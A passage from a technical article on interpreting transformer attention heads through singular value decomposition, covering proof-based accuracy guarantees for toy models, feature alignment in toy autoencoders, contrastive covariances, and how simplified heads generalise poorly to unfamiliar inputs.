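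The table's first singular value is about 7,800 and its second about 13, a ratio of about 620. Every entry of the query-side singular vector is close to 1/8, and the entries of the key-side vector rise steadily with the number, so the first singular term gives larger numbers higher scores, whichever number is in the query position. After the usual division by √32, the score rises by 1.236 on average from one number to the next, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

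For the OV circuit, a similar table shows how much attending to each number adds to the logit of each possible answer. The entry for the attended number itself exceeds the others in its row by about 22 on average, so the head copies what it attends to. Copying fails for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but this matters only when all four inputs are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of cases.

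Unlike an SVD of W_QK, this SVD includes the embeddings. The squared Frobenius error of the truncated table, divided by 64², is the mean squared score error when all pairs of tokens are equally likely. Truncating the table is therefore a case of the data-weighted truncation described earlier. The independence assumption is reasonable here because Gross and colleagues drew the four numbers independently. The table has rank at most 32, so even if the other 31 singular values were all as large as the second, the rank-one version would keep more than 99.99% of the squared Frobenius norm.

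### A proof as a worst-case ablation

An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained part of a model with zeros or averages and checks whether the model still works. A proof has to hold for anything the unexplained part might do, so Gross and colleagues use a "pessimal ablation", which sets that part to whatever value would reduce the model's performance most.

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program computes a number from the model's weights, and the argument establishes that this number can never exceed the true accuracy of any model with this architecture. The full proof is the argument plus a record of running the program, so its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A program that always returns zero gives a very short and useless proof, while running the model on every input gives an exact but very long one. (The argument assumes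 exact arithmetic. Gross and colleagues left the effect of computer rounding to future work.)

They wrote 102 such proof strategies. The table gives the mean results for the most relevant ones, with operation counts and unexplained dimensions rounded to powers of two. The unexplained dimensions are the free numbers that a proof still has to check by enumeration.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Certified accuracy |
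|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 2^30 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 2^14 | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 2^13 | 0.702 |
| Low-rank QK | 2^22 | 2^12 | 0.675 |
| Low-rank QK, error bounded by SVD alone | 2^22 | 2^12 | 0.284 |
| Quadratic QK | 2^21 | 2^12 | 0.316 |

The cubic proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions, so it is enough to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last (which supplies the query) and one other. If the model is right on every such input built from a sequence's numbers, it is also right on the sequence. The proof is called cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

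A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers. Instead, it groups all numbers that are at least some gap below the largest and combines the worst attention and the worst copied output in the group, even if they come from different numbers. The gap is needed because numbers close to the largest can add much more to the logit of a wrong answer. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined in detail, a number just below the largest gets about a third as much attention and can add around 13 to that logit, compared with about 0.3 for a number four below. The proof counts an input as an error if it contains a smaller number within the gap, which applies to about 6.9% of all inputs in that model.

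Taking the worst case of each part separately also ignores cancellations between parts. Suppose one part of a logit contains a quantity k and another contains −k. These terms cancel for every input, but adding each part's lowest possible value can combine values of k that never occur together. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof certifies 0.349 instead of 0.702.

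Most of the loss in certified accuracy occurs before any truncation. Certified accuracy falls by 0.30 from the proof that runs every input to the sub-cubic proof, and by only another 0.027 in the low-rank QK proof.

### Bounding what the summary leaves out

The proof needs an upper bound on the spread Δ from the previous section, which is the most the dropped part can change the difference between two keys' scores for the same query. The SVD gives a quick bound. Multiplying the error matrix by a vector with 1 for one key, −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere gives the change in that difference for each query. This vector has length √2, so the change can't exceed √2 times the error matrix's largest singular value. For a rank-one truncation, that value is the original matrix's second singular value, so if the second singular value is 13, the limit is about 18.

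Before the division by √32, neighbouring numbers differ in score by about 7 on average, so an error of 18 could reverse the order of two numbers that are two apart. The SVD bound does not rule this out because it covers every possible input vector, including those that combine many tokens in the way that makes the error largest, while an actual comparison involves only two tokens.

The "max row-diff" bound uses this restriction. Write the error matrix as a product AB, where row r belongs to a query and columns i and j belong to two keys. Then

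(AB)_ri − (AB)_rj = Σ_k A_rk (B_ki − B_kj) ≤ Σ_k |A_rk| max_{i,j} (B_ki − B_kj).

The last factor is the largest entry in row k of B minus the smallest. The program computes it once per row and reuses it for every query, so it never has to multiply A by B. The bound is pessimistic because it uses the worst pair of keys separately for each k, but it is tight enough for the low-rank QK proofs to certify 0.675.

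Gross and colleagues also compared models with different spectra. Among proofs that used the SVD bound, certified accuracy as a fraction of true accuracy rose with σ_1/σ_2, with an R² of 0.41. They take this as evidence that a more faithful summary gives a tighter guarantee at the same proof length. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the SVD bound is computed from the dropped singular values, so it loosens as σ_2 grows, whether or not the dropped part affects the model's answers. The ratio also leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and every model in the comparison is close to rank one.

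The fitted line gives about 0.56 for a model with the average ratio, well above the 0.284 in the table, so the plotted proofs probably combine the SVD bound with other improvements that the 0.284 proof lacks. If so, the max row-diff bound accounts for only part of the gain from 0.284 to 0.675.

### Why small errors in the factors become a large bound

Computing the table of scores means multiplying four matrices: the query-side embeddings, W_Q, W_K and the key-side embeddings. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof by summarising each matrix separately instead of multiplying them out.

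1. They split each embedding matrix into two rank-one parts and a remainder. The first part comes from the main singular direction of the score table, and the second is the largest singular term of what is left.
2. They split W_Q and W_K into one rank-one part and a remainder each.
3. Expanding the product gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 terms. In 35 of them at least one factor is rank one, so the whole term has rank at most one and is cheap to compute exactly.
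4. The last term is the product of the four remainders, and the proof has to bound it.

In the model they examined in detail, this last term actually changes the difference between two keys' scores by at most 1.85, about a quarter of the usual difference between neighbouring numbers. The bounds vary enormously with how much the program multiplies out.

| Method | Largest change in a score difference | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
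|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Max row-diff, with some factors multiplied out | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four factors | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff, one factor at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four factors | 2,732 | 390 |

The four remainders have largest singular values of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30, but the largest singular value of their product is only 7.6. The two figures would be equal if each matrix mapped the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next matrix stretches most. In these models the directions mostly don't line up, but a proof that treats the matrices separately can't use this fact.

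Frobenius norms do much worse because each one includes every direction in its matrix, so multiplying them counts combinations of directions that never occur. If each of the four remainders had 32 equal singular values, the product of their Frobenius norms would be 181 times the largest possible Frobenius norm of their product. The actual ratio is about 160 (1,932 to 12).

The main text of the paper says that summarising each factor separately leads to a trivial accuracy bound. The appendix is less absolute, describing 43 as large but usable and 2,732 as unusable, since the largest and smallest numbers are only 63 steps apart. The bound of 97 is worse than 43 but still useful, because the program can compute it in time proportional to the number of parameters. The quadratic QK proofs are based on it and still certify 0.316.

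Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors". Multiplying just four matrices in one head gives a bound of 97 on an error of 1.85, and a deep model multiplies many more. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers. If so, understanding the mechanism better would not shorten the proof.

### Actual damage and damage that cannot be ruled out

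The certified accuracy of 0.284 is a lower bound on the accuracy of the original model, which is 0.9992. It is not the accuracy of a model with a rank-one score table, because the low-rank summary is only a step in the proof. The gap between the two figures measures errors that the model does not make but the proof could not rule out.

The average error of the rank-one summary must be small. With 31 dropped singular values no larger than about 13, the root-mean-square error over all pairs of tokens is at most √31 × 13/64, or about 1.1. This is roughly a sixth of the usual score difference between neighbouring numbers. Individual pairs could have larger errors, but such pairs would have to be rare. The average doesn't identify which inputs contain them, so it can't replace the worst-case bound in a proof, but it is a better guide to how well the summary describes the head.

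The direct path, which carries the last token's embedding straight to the output without passing through the head, gives a more extreme example. Its entries are only about 2.5 in size, compared with the head's average margin of about 22, and it contributes negligibly to performance. Yet when Gross and colleagues approximated it by a low-rank matrix and bounded the error by SVD alone, certified accuracy fell to 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. These are probably inputs that repeat one number four times, where it makes no difference how the head divides its attention.

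### Why the OV side resisted compression

Low-rank approximation worked on the QK side because the only information the head needs about each key is its size. A rank-one OV table would not work for copying, because its rows are all multiples of the same vector. The highest logit would always belong to that vector's largest entry or, if the multiple is negative, its smallest, so the head could copy at most two of the 64 numbers correctly.

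Gross and colleagues could not bound the OV table efficiently without multiplying it out, and it was unclear how to apply the max row-diff bound to it. With v for the vocabulary size and d for the model's width, the QK summary reduces the work of checking the score table from about v²d operations to vd², but the OV table still takes v²d. The whole proof therefore gets no shorter in order of magnitude, and for these small models its operation count even rounds to a higher power of two.

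### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues propose using proofs to grade explanations. An explanation that captures more of the mechanism leaves less to check by enumeration, so it should allow a shorter proof. A more faithful explanation should give a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts this view and uses proof length to measure an explanation's simplicity and the tightness of the guarantee to measure its accuracy.

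The results support the link between understanding and proof length, since the number of unexplained dimensions falls from 2^30 to about 2^12 as the proofs get shorter. Across all strategies, however, more understanding goes with worse guarantees, because shorter proofs compress the model more and lose more in the process. A fair comparison of tightness therefore needs proofs of roughly similar length.

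The certified accuracy depends partly on the choice of inequality. For the same model and decomposition, the bounds in the error table range from 5.67 to 2,732. Gross and colleagues would not attribute this purely to mathematical skill. They think the max row-diff bound succeeds because, once the model's main singular terms are removed, any two tokens have similar components along each coordinate of the residual stream. A low certified accuracy could therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or that nobody has found the right way to use it.

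The proofs also work for longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2^148 operations, but the cubic proof certified 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes. The low-rank QK proof certified 54.7%.

### From worst cases to typical cases

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic arguments, which estimate what the unexplained part typically does. These estimates would assume that errors are unrelated unless there is a known reason for them to be correlated, so the errors could cancel. Talk slides from the Topos Institute (2024) list heuristic arguments as one possible response to noise, alongside fine-tuning and sampling.

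One of their checks indicates how well a typical-case estimate might work. They replaced the entries of the four remainder matrices with random values from the same distribution and repeated this 100 times. The largest change in a score difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. This is far closer to the true 1.85 than any of the bounds that avoid multiplying everything out, but it is about four standard deviations too low, so the remainders are not pure noise. The errors are larger for larger numbers, perhaps because a large maximum is usually further from the next-largest number, so mistakes in the scores increase the training loss less. A typical-case estimate that left out this pattern would understate the error.

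Later work has made progress on such estimates, though not for truncated attention heads. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for wide MLPs with random, untrained weights. It estimates a network's average loss from the weights, without running the network on sampled inputs, and is substantially more efficient than sampling. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) discussed ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by sampling, in transformers with one to four layers. These models contain attention, but the methods estimate the probability of a rare output, not the error from simplifying a head.

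Work on proofs has also moved mainly towards MLP layers. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) sought a useful bound for the MLP in models that add numbers modulo a fixed value, using an amount of computation proportional to the number of parameters. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses the need to write each proof by hand, outlining how to build one from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of several layers with one shared set of features. At each layer, the proof multiplies the accumulated error by the largest factor by which the layer could magnify it, then adds the new error.

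Errors therefore compound across layers here too. With current crosscoders, the bound is informative for a single MLP layer but not for a full model. The paper derives an explicit formula for the error from interacting features in MLP layers, but leaves open how to extend it to other layers.

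## Toy models in which the features are known

In the models that find the largest number, a single QK direction accounted for almost all of the QK circuit's effect, and the scores of the 64 numbers showed what that direction meant. A head in a language model may respond to many different things. The SVD splits its QK matrix into perpendicular directions ordered by size, as it would any matrix, even one of random numbers. A singular direction is a feature only if it carries a consistent meaning that the model uses. Some studies assume that singular directions meet this condition. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2024), for example, proposes that the singular vectors of the query-key interaction are pairs of feature directions. This is hard to check in a real model because nobody knows its true features, but in a toy model one can compare the singular vectors directly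 with the known features.

### An autoencoder with one attention head

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, built a toy model whose input is a list of feature strengths. Each feature is present with a fixed probability, at a strength between 0 and 1. The model learns a direction for each feature and adds up these directions, weighted by strength, to form a token vector. An autoencoder then estimates the strengths from that vector. There are usually more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap and the features interfere with one another.

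An attention head compares one query token with several key tokens, using the usual score x^T W_QK y. The researchers set the target scores with a table T. When feature i is present in the query and feature j in the key, the target score increases by T_ij multiplied by the strengths of both features. Training minimises the autoencoder's error plus a penalty for the difference between the head's attention pattern and the target pattern. The model learns the feature directions and the head's weights together.

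In Franco and colleagues' toy model without an attention head, 20 features in 10 dimensions settle into ten pairs of opposite directions, one pair per dimension. They then added a head that should attend when one chosen feature is in the query and another is in the key. After training, W_QK had only one large singular value. Its left singular vector pointed along the query feature and its right singular vector along the key feature. Both features also became perpendicular to the other 18.

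The larger experiment had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, with target scores falling from 26 to 7 in steps of one. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the target scores, so the largest singular directions matter most in this model.

Some design choices make this outcome more likely. Each query feature of interest has exactly one partner among the key features. If a query feature had two equally important partners, the SVD would return the sum of their directions, even if they were perpendicular. The features also have the same range of strengths. But in a real model, a feature written at a larger scale can have the same effect on the scores with a smaller singular value.

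Within this design, four pairs of interest still aligned when Franco and colleagues varied the weight of the attention penalty by a factor of 100, the number of features from 10 to 30 and the head dimension from 4 to 10. Alignment failed when each feature appeared in less than about 4% of tokens, because a given pair then occurs in only about 0.14% of query–key combinations, too rarely for the model to learn it. They also found alignment in a version with rotary position embeddings when they used the singular vectors of the QK matrix at distance zero.

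### How features and weights move during training

In a smaller run with four pairs, the most important pair aligned first. Its query feature hardly moved during training, while the head's first left singular vector rotated towards it and settled around step 1,500. The second singular vector kept moving until about step 4,000. The second query feature then shifted abruptly towards a direction perpendicular to the first.

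Franco and colleagues attribute this to the combined effect of two pressures. The attention penalty pulls the singular vectors towards the features, and the reconstruction error pushes the features apart, which matters because the features can all align with singular vectors only if they are nearly perpendicular.

The toy model in the larger experiment has enough dimensions to give each of the 40 features of interest its own, with the other 60 features sharing the remaining 10. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with up to 64 singular directions each, or up to 9,216 query-side directions in a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. Heads may share features, or some features may overlap, but the experiments cover only one head at a time and don't show which happens.

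### What the theorems prove

The theorems about alignment treat the features as fixed and consider a single pair of interest. Let x_1, …, x_N be the unit vectors of the query features and y_1, …, y_N those of the key features, and define

S_X = x_1 x_1^T + … + x_N x_N^T,

with S_Y defined in the same way for the keys. Both matrices must be invertible. Each token is the sum of a random subset of features, drawn independently, and there are at least two keys.

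Ideally the score would be 1 when x_1 is in the query and y_1 in the key, and 0 otherwise. With more features than dimensions, usually no QK matrix achieves this exactly. The target attention pattern therefore comes from the matrix

α (S_X^{-1} x_1)(S_Y^{-1} y_1)^T,

which is, up to the scale α, the least-squares fit to the ideal scores for individual features.

This matrix uniquely minimises the expected attention loss (Theorem 1). The loss is lowest when the head reproduces the target pattern on every input. Two sets of scores produce the same pattern only if they differ by a constant, so the differences between the keys' scores must match the target. The random tokens vary in every direction, so only one matrix matches all these differences. The trained matrix therefore has rank one, and its singular vectors point along S_X^{-1} x_1 and S_Y^{-1} y_1.

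The theorem shows that the attention patterns determine the matrix, and that the singular vectors are not quite the features. Multiplying by S_X^{-1} (a form of whitening) turns x_1 away from directions in which many other features lie, which reduces interference. The theorem doesn't explain why a head would become low-rank, because the target is low-rank by construction.

By Corollary 1, the singular vectors point exactly along x_1 and y_1 if S_X and S_Y are multiples of the identity, because whitening then changes only lengths. Features can satisfy this condition, called isotropy, without being perpendicular, as three unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane do.

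**Theorem 2** covers features that are close to isotropic. Write S_X = (N/D)(I + E_X), where D is the number of dimensions, and define E_Y in the same way for the keys. Suppose that both spectral norms are below 1/2, and let

τ = 4‖E_X‖‖E_Y‖ + 2‖E_X‖ + 2‖E_Y‖.

If τ < 1, the sine of the angle between each singular vector and its feature is less than τ/(1 − τ). A sine can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only for τ < 1/2. If E_X and E_Y have the same norm, that norm must be below about 0.11 for the bound to be informative.

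Real features appear to be far outside this range. Franco and colleagues estimated ‖E_X‖ for each layer of GPT-2 small. They used the 24,576 directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned from the layer's activations as the features. (A sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.) The estimates ranged from 10 to 55, roughly 90 to 490 times the useful limit.

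To find out what happens there, they froze the toy model's features, stretched them along one random direction and trained only the head. Close to the largest distortion measured in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector was still above 0.75. The theorem's bound is clearly loose, but 0.75 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, and a random direction in ten dimensions has an average best match of about 0.61 with ten perpendicular axes. Multiplying the singular vectors by S_X to undo the whitening improved the match considerably. In a real model, that correction would require a good estimate of the features one is trying to find.

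Theorem 3 considers how the features move when W_QK is fixed. It assumes that one feature pair (x_1, y_1) already aligns with the top singular vectors and lets a second pair (x_2, y_2) vary. The loss includes a penalty (λ/2)(y_2 · y_1)² for overlap. If some choice of unit vectors achieves the lowest possible attention loss with y_2 perpendicular to y_1, then every optimum has y_2 perpendicular to y_1.

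This is close to assuming the conclusion, since the penalty directly rewards perpendicular features. The penalty also differs from the toy model's own reconstruction error, which allows opposite features, as the ten opposite pairs show. The penalty is largest for such features. None of the theorems proves that several pairs align when the model learns features and weights together, so the evidence for this comes from the experiments.

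Evidence from real models has to be indirect. If singular directions align with features, a few of those directions should account for an attention score when only a few relevant features are present. Franco and colleagues report this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia.

### More feature pairs than dimensions

A head with dimension 5 has only five singular directions with nonzero singular values. Franco and colleagues gave such a head between five and ten feature pairs to detect, with declining target scores. The pairs with the highest targets each kept their own singular direction, and all the others shared the one with the smallest singular value. With ten pairs, about six shared that direction. The head can't distinguish these pairs and may match a query feature from one with a key feature from another. Heads with dimension 10 behaved the same way.

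This result favours truncation, because the direction most likely to be dropped is also the hardest to interpret. But it is preliminary, covers only heads with at most twice as many pairs as dimensions, and doesn't show what happens when a head responds to hundreds of features.

### Two overlapping features

If the features of interest do not become perpendicular, the SVD mixes them. Take two perpendicular query features, x_1 and x_2, and two key features of length 1, y_1 and y_2, which are 60 degrees apart. The simplest head that matches x_1 with y_1 and x_2 with y_2 has the QK matrix

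x_1 y_1^T + x_2 y_2^T.

Its singular values are about 1.22 and 0.71. The larger one corresponds to the direction halfway between y_1 and y_2 on the key side and halfway between x_1 and x_2 on the query side. The smaller one corresponds to the differences, y_1 − y_2 and x_1 − x_2, so none of the four singular vectors is a feature.

This head gives mismatched pairs a score of 0.5 because y_1 and y_2 overlap. A different matrix removes this interference, giving matched pairs a score of 1 and mismatched pairs a score of 0. It has the same singular directions but in the opposite order, with a singular value of about 1.41 for the difference direction and about 0.82 for the halfway direction.

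| Scores | x_1 with y_1 | x_1 with y_2 | x_2 with y_1 | x_2 with y_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Simple sum, rank one | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Interference removed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Interference removed, rank one | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Both truncations keep 75% of the squared Frobenius norm. For the simple sum, the truncated head can no longer distinguish between the keys. For the other matrix, truncation lowers every score by 0.5, which softmax cancels, so the attention pattern stays exactly the same. But that matrix's top singular direction represents a contrast between two features, so reading it as a single concept would misinterpret the head.

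The correction that Theorem 1 suggests doesn't help here, because multiplying the key-side singular vectors by S_Y = y_1 y_1^T + y_2 y_2^T changes their lengths but not their directions. Whitening accounts for the tilt of a single pair of interest, but it doesn't account for the mixing of two pairs.

### Nearly equal singular values

Singular vectors can mix features even when the features are perpendicular. Suppose a head matches x_1 with y_1 and x_2 with y_2 equally strongly, where x_1 is perpendicular to x_2 and y_1 to y_2. Its QK matrix x_1 y_1^T + x_2 y_2^T then has two equal singular values, so its singular vectors are not unique and need not be the features.

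When the values are nearly equal, Wedin's theorem limits how far a small change in the matrix can turn the singular vectors. For the top pair, if E is the change and θ is the angle by which either vector turns,

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / δ,

where ‖E‖ is the spectral norm of E, and δ is the largest singular value of the original matrix minus the second-largest of the changed one. Franco and colleagues use this inequality to prove Theorem 2. There the matrix x_1 y_1^T has only one nonzero singular value, so the gap is as wide as it could be.

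Suppose instead that a head matches the two pairs with strengths 1.01 and 0.99, and that a small error adds 0.01(x_1 y_2^T + x_2 y_1^T). The error is about 1% of the matrix in spectral norm, but it rotates the top singular vectors by 22.5 degrees, within the bound of about 24 degrees given by Wedin's theorem. With strengths of 1.5 and 0.5, the same error rotates them by only 0.6 degrees. The toy experiments avoid the problem by giving every pair a different target score.

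When two singular values are nearly equal, the plane containing both of their directions is much more stable than either direction alone, provided the next singular value is well below both. It is therefore safer to interpret directions with nearly equal singular values together, as one subspace. A rank-k truncation is also less stable if its cut-off falls between nearly equal singular values, because a small change in the weights can alter which directions it keeps.

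### Contrastive covariances

Another approach is to choose a feature first and then look for the subspaces where a head's queries and keys interact through it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this by comparing two keys for the same query q. The key k_+ matches the query on the chosen feature and k_− does not, while everything else about the two keys stays the same. Averaging over many examples gives

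ΔC = E[q k_+^T] − E[q k_−^T].

Anything the two keys share cancels, leaving the part that depends on the match. The SVD of ΔC then provides one basis for the feature in query space and another in key space. Lee and colleagues estimate the feature's rank as the number of singular values needed to keep 99% of ΔC's squared Frobenius norm.

One test uses a retrieval task. A single attention head receives 16 items, each carrying two hidden variables and a label, and a selector carrying the same hidden variables as one of the items. The head has to output that item's label. The selector and the items encode the variables in different directions, so the head must learn which query directions correspond to which key directions.

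When the two variables together needed fewer dimensions than the head had, the method recovered the correct rank of each variable. To check the subspaces, Lee and colleagues swapped two items' key coordinates within them. Swapping the coordinates for both variables moved all the attention from the original item to the new one, while swapping in random subspaces of the same size moved much less. The method failed when the variables didn't fit in the head's dimensions, because the head compressed them into shared dimensions.

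They also applied it to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits or animals. In Llama, each of five categories had rank one, and swapping coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved much, but not all, of the attention to an item from another category.

Another test used prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and then ask which box holds one of them. Heads can find the answer from the object's position in the order or from its identity. The order subspace usually had two or three dimensions and the identity subspace nine or ten. Swapping coordinates in both subspaces moved most of the attention. Because the scores are linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could also split each score into a part from order, a part from identity and a remainder. In their example, order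 and identity did not account for the whole score.

The method can separate overlapping features that the SVD of W_QK mixes. In the example with y_1 and y_2 60 degrees apart, the difference between keys that contain y_1 and otherwise identical keys that don't is y_1, whatever its angle to y_2, so ΔC contains only W_K y_1 on the key side. A second comparison, for y_2, finds W_K y_2. Because each feature has its own decomposition, the directions of different features don't have to be perpendicular. However, overlapping subspaces share part of the score, and how it is divided between them depends on which feature one removes first.

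Plain SVD needs no examples or hypothesis about what the head does, and its terms add up to the whole score. Contrastive covariances find only the features that a researcher thought to test, and those features may not match the units the model uses. For instance, in the retrieval task with continuous variables, the comparison treated each variable as one feature, but the head split it into independent components.

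A large singular value of ΔC also does not guarantee a large effect on attention. The average difference between the scores of k_+ and k_−, before scaling, is the sum of σ_i (u_i · v_i) over the singular directions of ΔC, so a direction pair with u_i perpendicular to v_i adds nothing to this difference, however large σ_i is. The swapping experiments are therefore an essential part of the evidence.

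Unlike W_QK, ΔC depends on the choice of factors W_Q and W_K. Multiplying them by R and R^{-T} turns ΔC into R ΔC R^{-1}. The exact rank stays the same, but the singular values generally change, so the number of singular values needed to reach 99% can change too.

Other methods start from features that researchers have already extracted from activations. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, expresses attention scores as a bilinear function of the features active at the query and key positions, so each pair of features makes its own contribution to the score. Lee and colleagues' method uses suitable pairs of examples instead of previously extracted features. They compared their subspaces with random ones and with the principal components of the queries and keys, but not with the top singular directions of W_QK, so it is unclear how often plain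 SVD would have found the same subspaces.

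## Controlled tests on inputs unlike the training data

Researchers who reduce a head to a few singular directions usually check the result on text similar to the text they started from. If the reduced head behaves like the original there, they treat the remaining directions as the explanation. Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested whether that agreement carries over to other inputs in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on tasks that let them control how test inputs differed from training inputs, simplified the attention, and compared each simplified model with its original. In the main experiment, four dimensions gave nearly 100% agreement on familiar structures, but agreement dropped on new structures that the original model handled.

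They applied SVD to the queries and keys that a head computes on training inputs, not to W_QK itself, so the training data helps determine which directions count as large. This leaves open how far the result applies to truncated weight matrices.

### Balanced brackets

In the bracket language, each opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type, and the most recently opened bracket closes first, so "([]{})" is valid and "([)]" is not. Friedman and colleagues used 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, where depth is the number of brackets open at once. To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent bracket that is still open, skipping any pairs that have opened and closed since. Two attention layers can do this if the first computes the depth at each position and the second attends to the latest opening bracket at the right depth.

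The structure of a string is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of their type, so "([])" and "{<>}" have the same structure. Twenty pairs of brackets can form more than six billion structures (ignoring the limit on depth), so it is easy to find structures that are not in a model's training data. The test inputs included strings with structures seen in training, strings with new structures, and strings nested more deeply than any in training.

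The simplification affects only the second layer's queries and keys. After training, the researchers projected these vectors onto their top k singular vectors and left the rest of the model alone. If queries and keys share one projection P, the score before scaling becomes

(W_Q x)^T P (W_K y) = x^T (W_Q^T P W_K) y.

The projected head thus has a QK matrix of rank at most k, but this matrix generally differs from the one produced by truncating the SVD of W_QK. Friedman and colleagues then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and simplified models' attention patterns, and counted how often the two models made the same prediction.

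From the results on familiar structures, a researcher would have concluded that the second layer needs four dimensions. Four were too few for the unfamiliar structures. The original model still closed those brackets correctly, so it must have been using something in the queries and keys that the projection had removed. Keeping every dimension would eliminate the gap by construction, but the results on familiar structures didn't show how many more were necessary.

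With eight dimensions, the errors varied with depth, and Friedman and colleagues attributed them to features lost in the projection. An SVD of activations could lose a feature that deep nesting requires if that feature is rare in the training data. In an invented example, one direction of the keys has a component of 0.2 on every training token, while another, which separates two deep levels, has a component of 3 on one token in a thousand and zero elsewhere. The mean squares are 0.04 and 0.009, so the SVD ranks the first direction higher. Dropping the second direction would have little effect on the fit to the training data, but in a test set where half the tokens are deeply nested, its mean square is 4.5.

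This kind of simplification is also partly arbitrary, because the largest directions of the queries and keys depend on W_Q and W_K, and different pairs of these matrices can produce the same attention scores. Two models with identical behaviour could therefore lose different features when a researcher projects their queries and keys to the same number of dimensions.

### Clustering and one-hot attention

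Clustering has the same problem as SVD. Friedman and colleagues also simplified the models by clustering, which replaces each query or key with the centre of a group of similar vectors. These centres also come from training inputs, so a query for a depth that never occurred in training has no centre of its own and is replaced with the nearest one, which belongs to another depth.

One-hot attention, which gives all the attention to the token with the highest score, needs no data. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, the one-hot model matched brackets slightly better than the original. It is still unfaithful as an explanation, because it would lead a researcher to expect correct answers in some cases where the original model fails.

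The likely reason is that softmax never gives any token exactly zero attention. If the right bracket's score is 5 higher than every other token's, it gets 88% of the attention when there are 20 others and 60% when there are 100. One-hot attention gives it 100% in both cases, which removes a weakness of the original model.

One-hot attention also assumes a head that selects one token. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) found that two-layer transformers trained on bracket languages did not typically show the expected pattern of attention to the last open bracket, even when they generalised almost perfectly on familiar inputs and reasonably well on others. In theory, uniform attention over all earlier tokens can be enough for the task. One-hot attention would replace such a model's mechanism with a different one.

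### Code completion

Bracket strings are artificial, so Friedman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a code-completion task. They trained models on Java and tested them on Java with deeper nesting and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models again matched the originals less closely on the unfamiliar inputs.

The gaps were larger for algorithmic predictions, which require the model to follow a rule across the earlier code. This may be because many other predictions depend little on precise attention. If nearby words make a semicolon likely, the model can still predict it when a head attends to slightly the wrong place. But to close the correct bracket, the model has to find one particular earlier token, so an error in the attention pattern directly affects the prediction. Average agreement over all tokens would then hide the failure, because easy predictions outnumber those that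 depend on precise attention.

Some of the drop in agreement could arise because the model was trained on Java and is presumably less confident on Go. When its top two predictions have similar probabilities, a small error is enough to swap them. The same truncation error would then produce more disagreements even if the simplified attention were no worse than before. This matters less for the unfamiliar bracket structures, which the original model still handled.

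### An earlier case in a large model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar failure in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, they studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions. They found several "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer (A, B, C or D) and raise that letter's logit.

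For each such head, they collected queries at the last token and keys at the four labels from 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and applied an SVD to the combined set. Three components captured about 65–80% of the variance. When they recomputed the attention to the labels using only these three components, the model performed as well as it did with the full queries and keys.

Lieberum and colleagues then changed the prompts. Using new separators or leaving out the introduction made no significant difference, but when random capital letters replaced A, B, C and D, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Numbers were not a useful test because Chinchilla itself did badly with them as labels. They concluded that the subspace partly encodes a general feature, "nth item in a list", and partly something specific to A, B, C and D. Within the subspace, the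 queries and keys for other labels pointed in roughly the same directions as before but had smaller components. Since the score multiplies the two, halving both would cut the differences between scores to a quarter.

The number three may depend more on the prompts than on the head. The keys for the four labels formed four tight clusters, and four points span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted. An SVD of such data would find about three important components no matter how many the head could use for other labels. Similarly, the number of dimensions that the bracket models seemed to need on familiar structures may partly reflect how little those structures varied.

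### Would truncating the weights avoid the problem?

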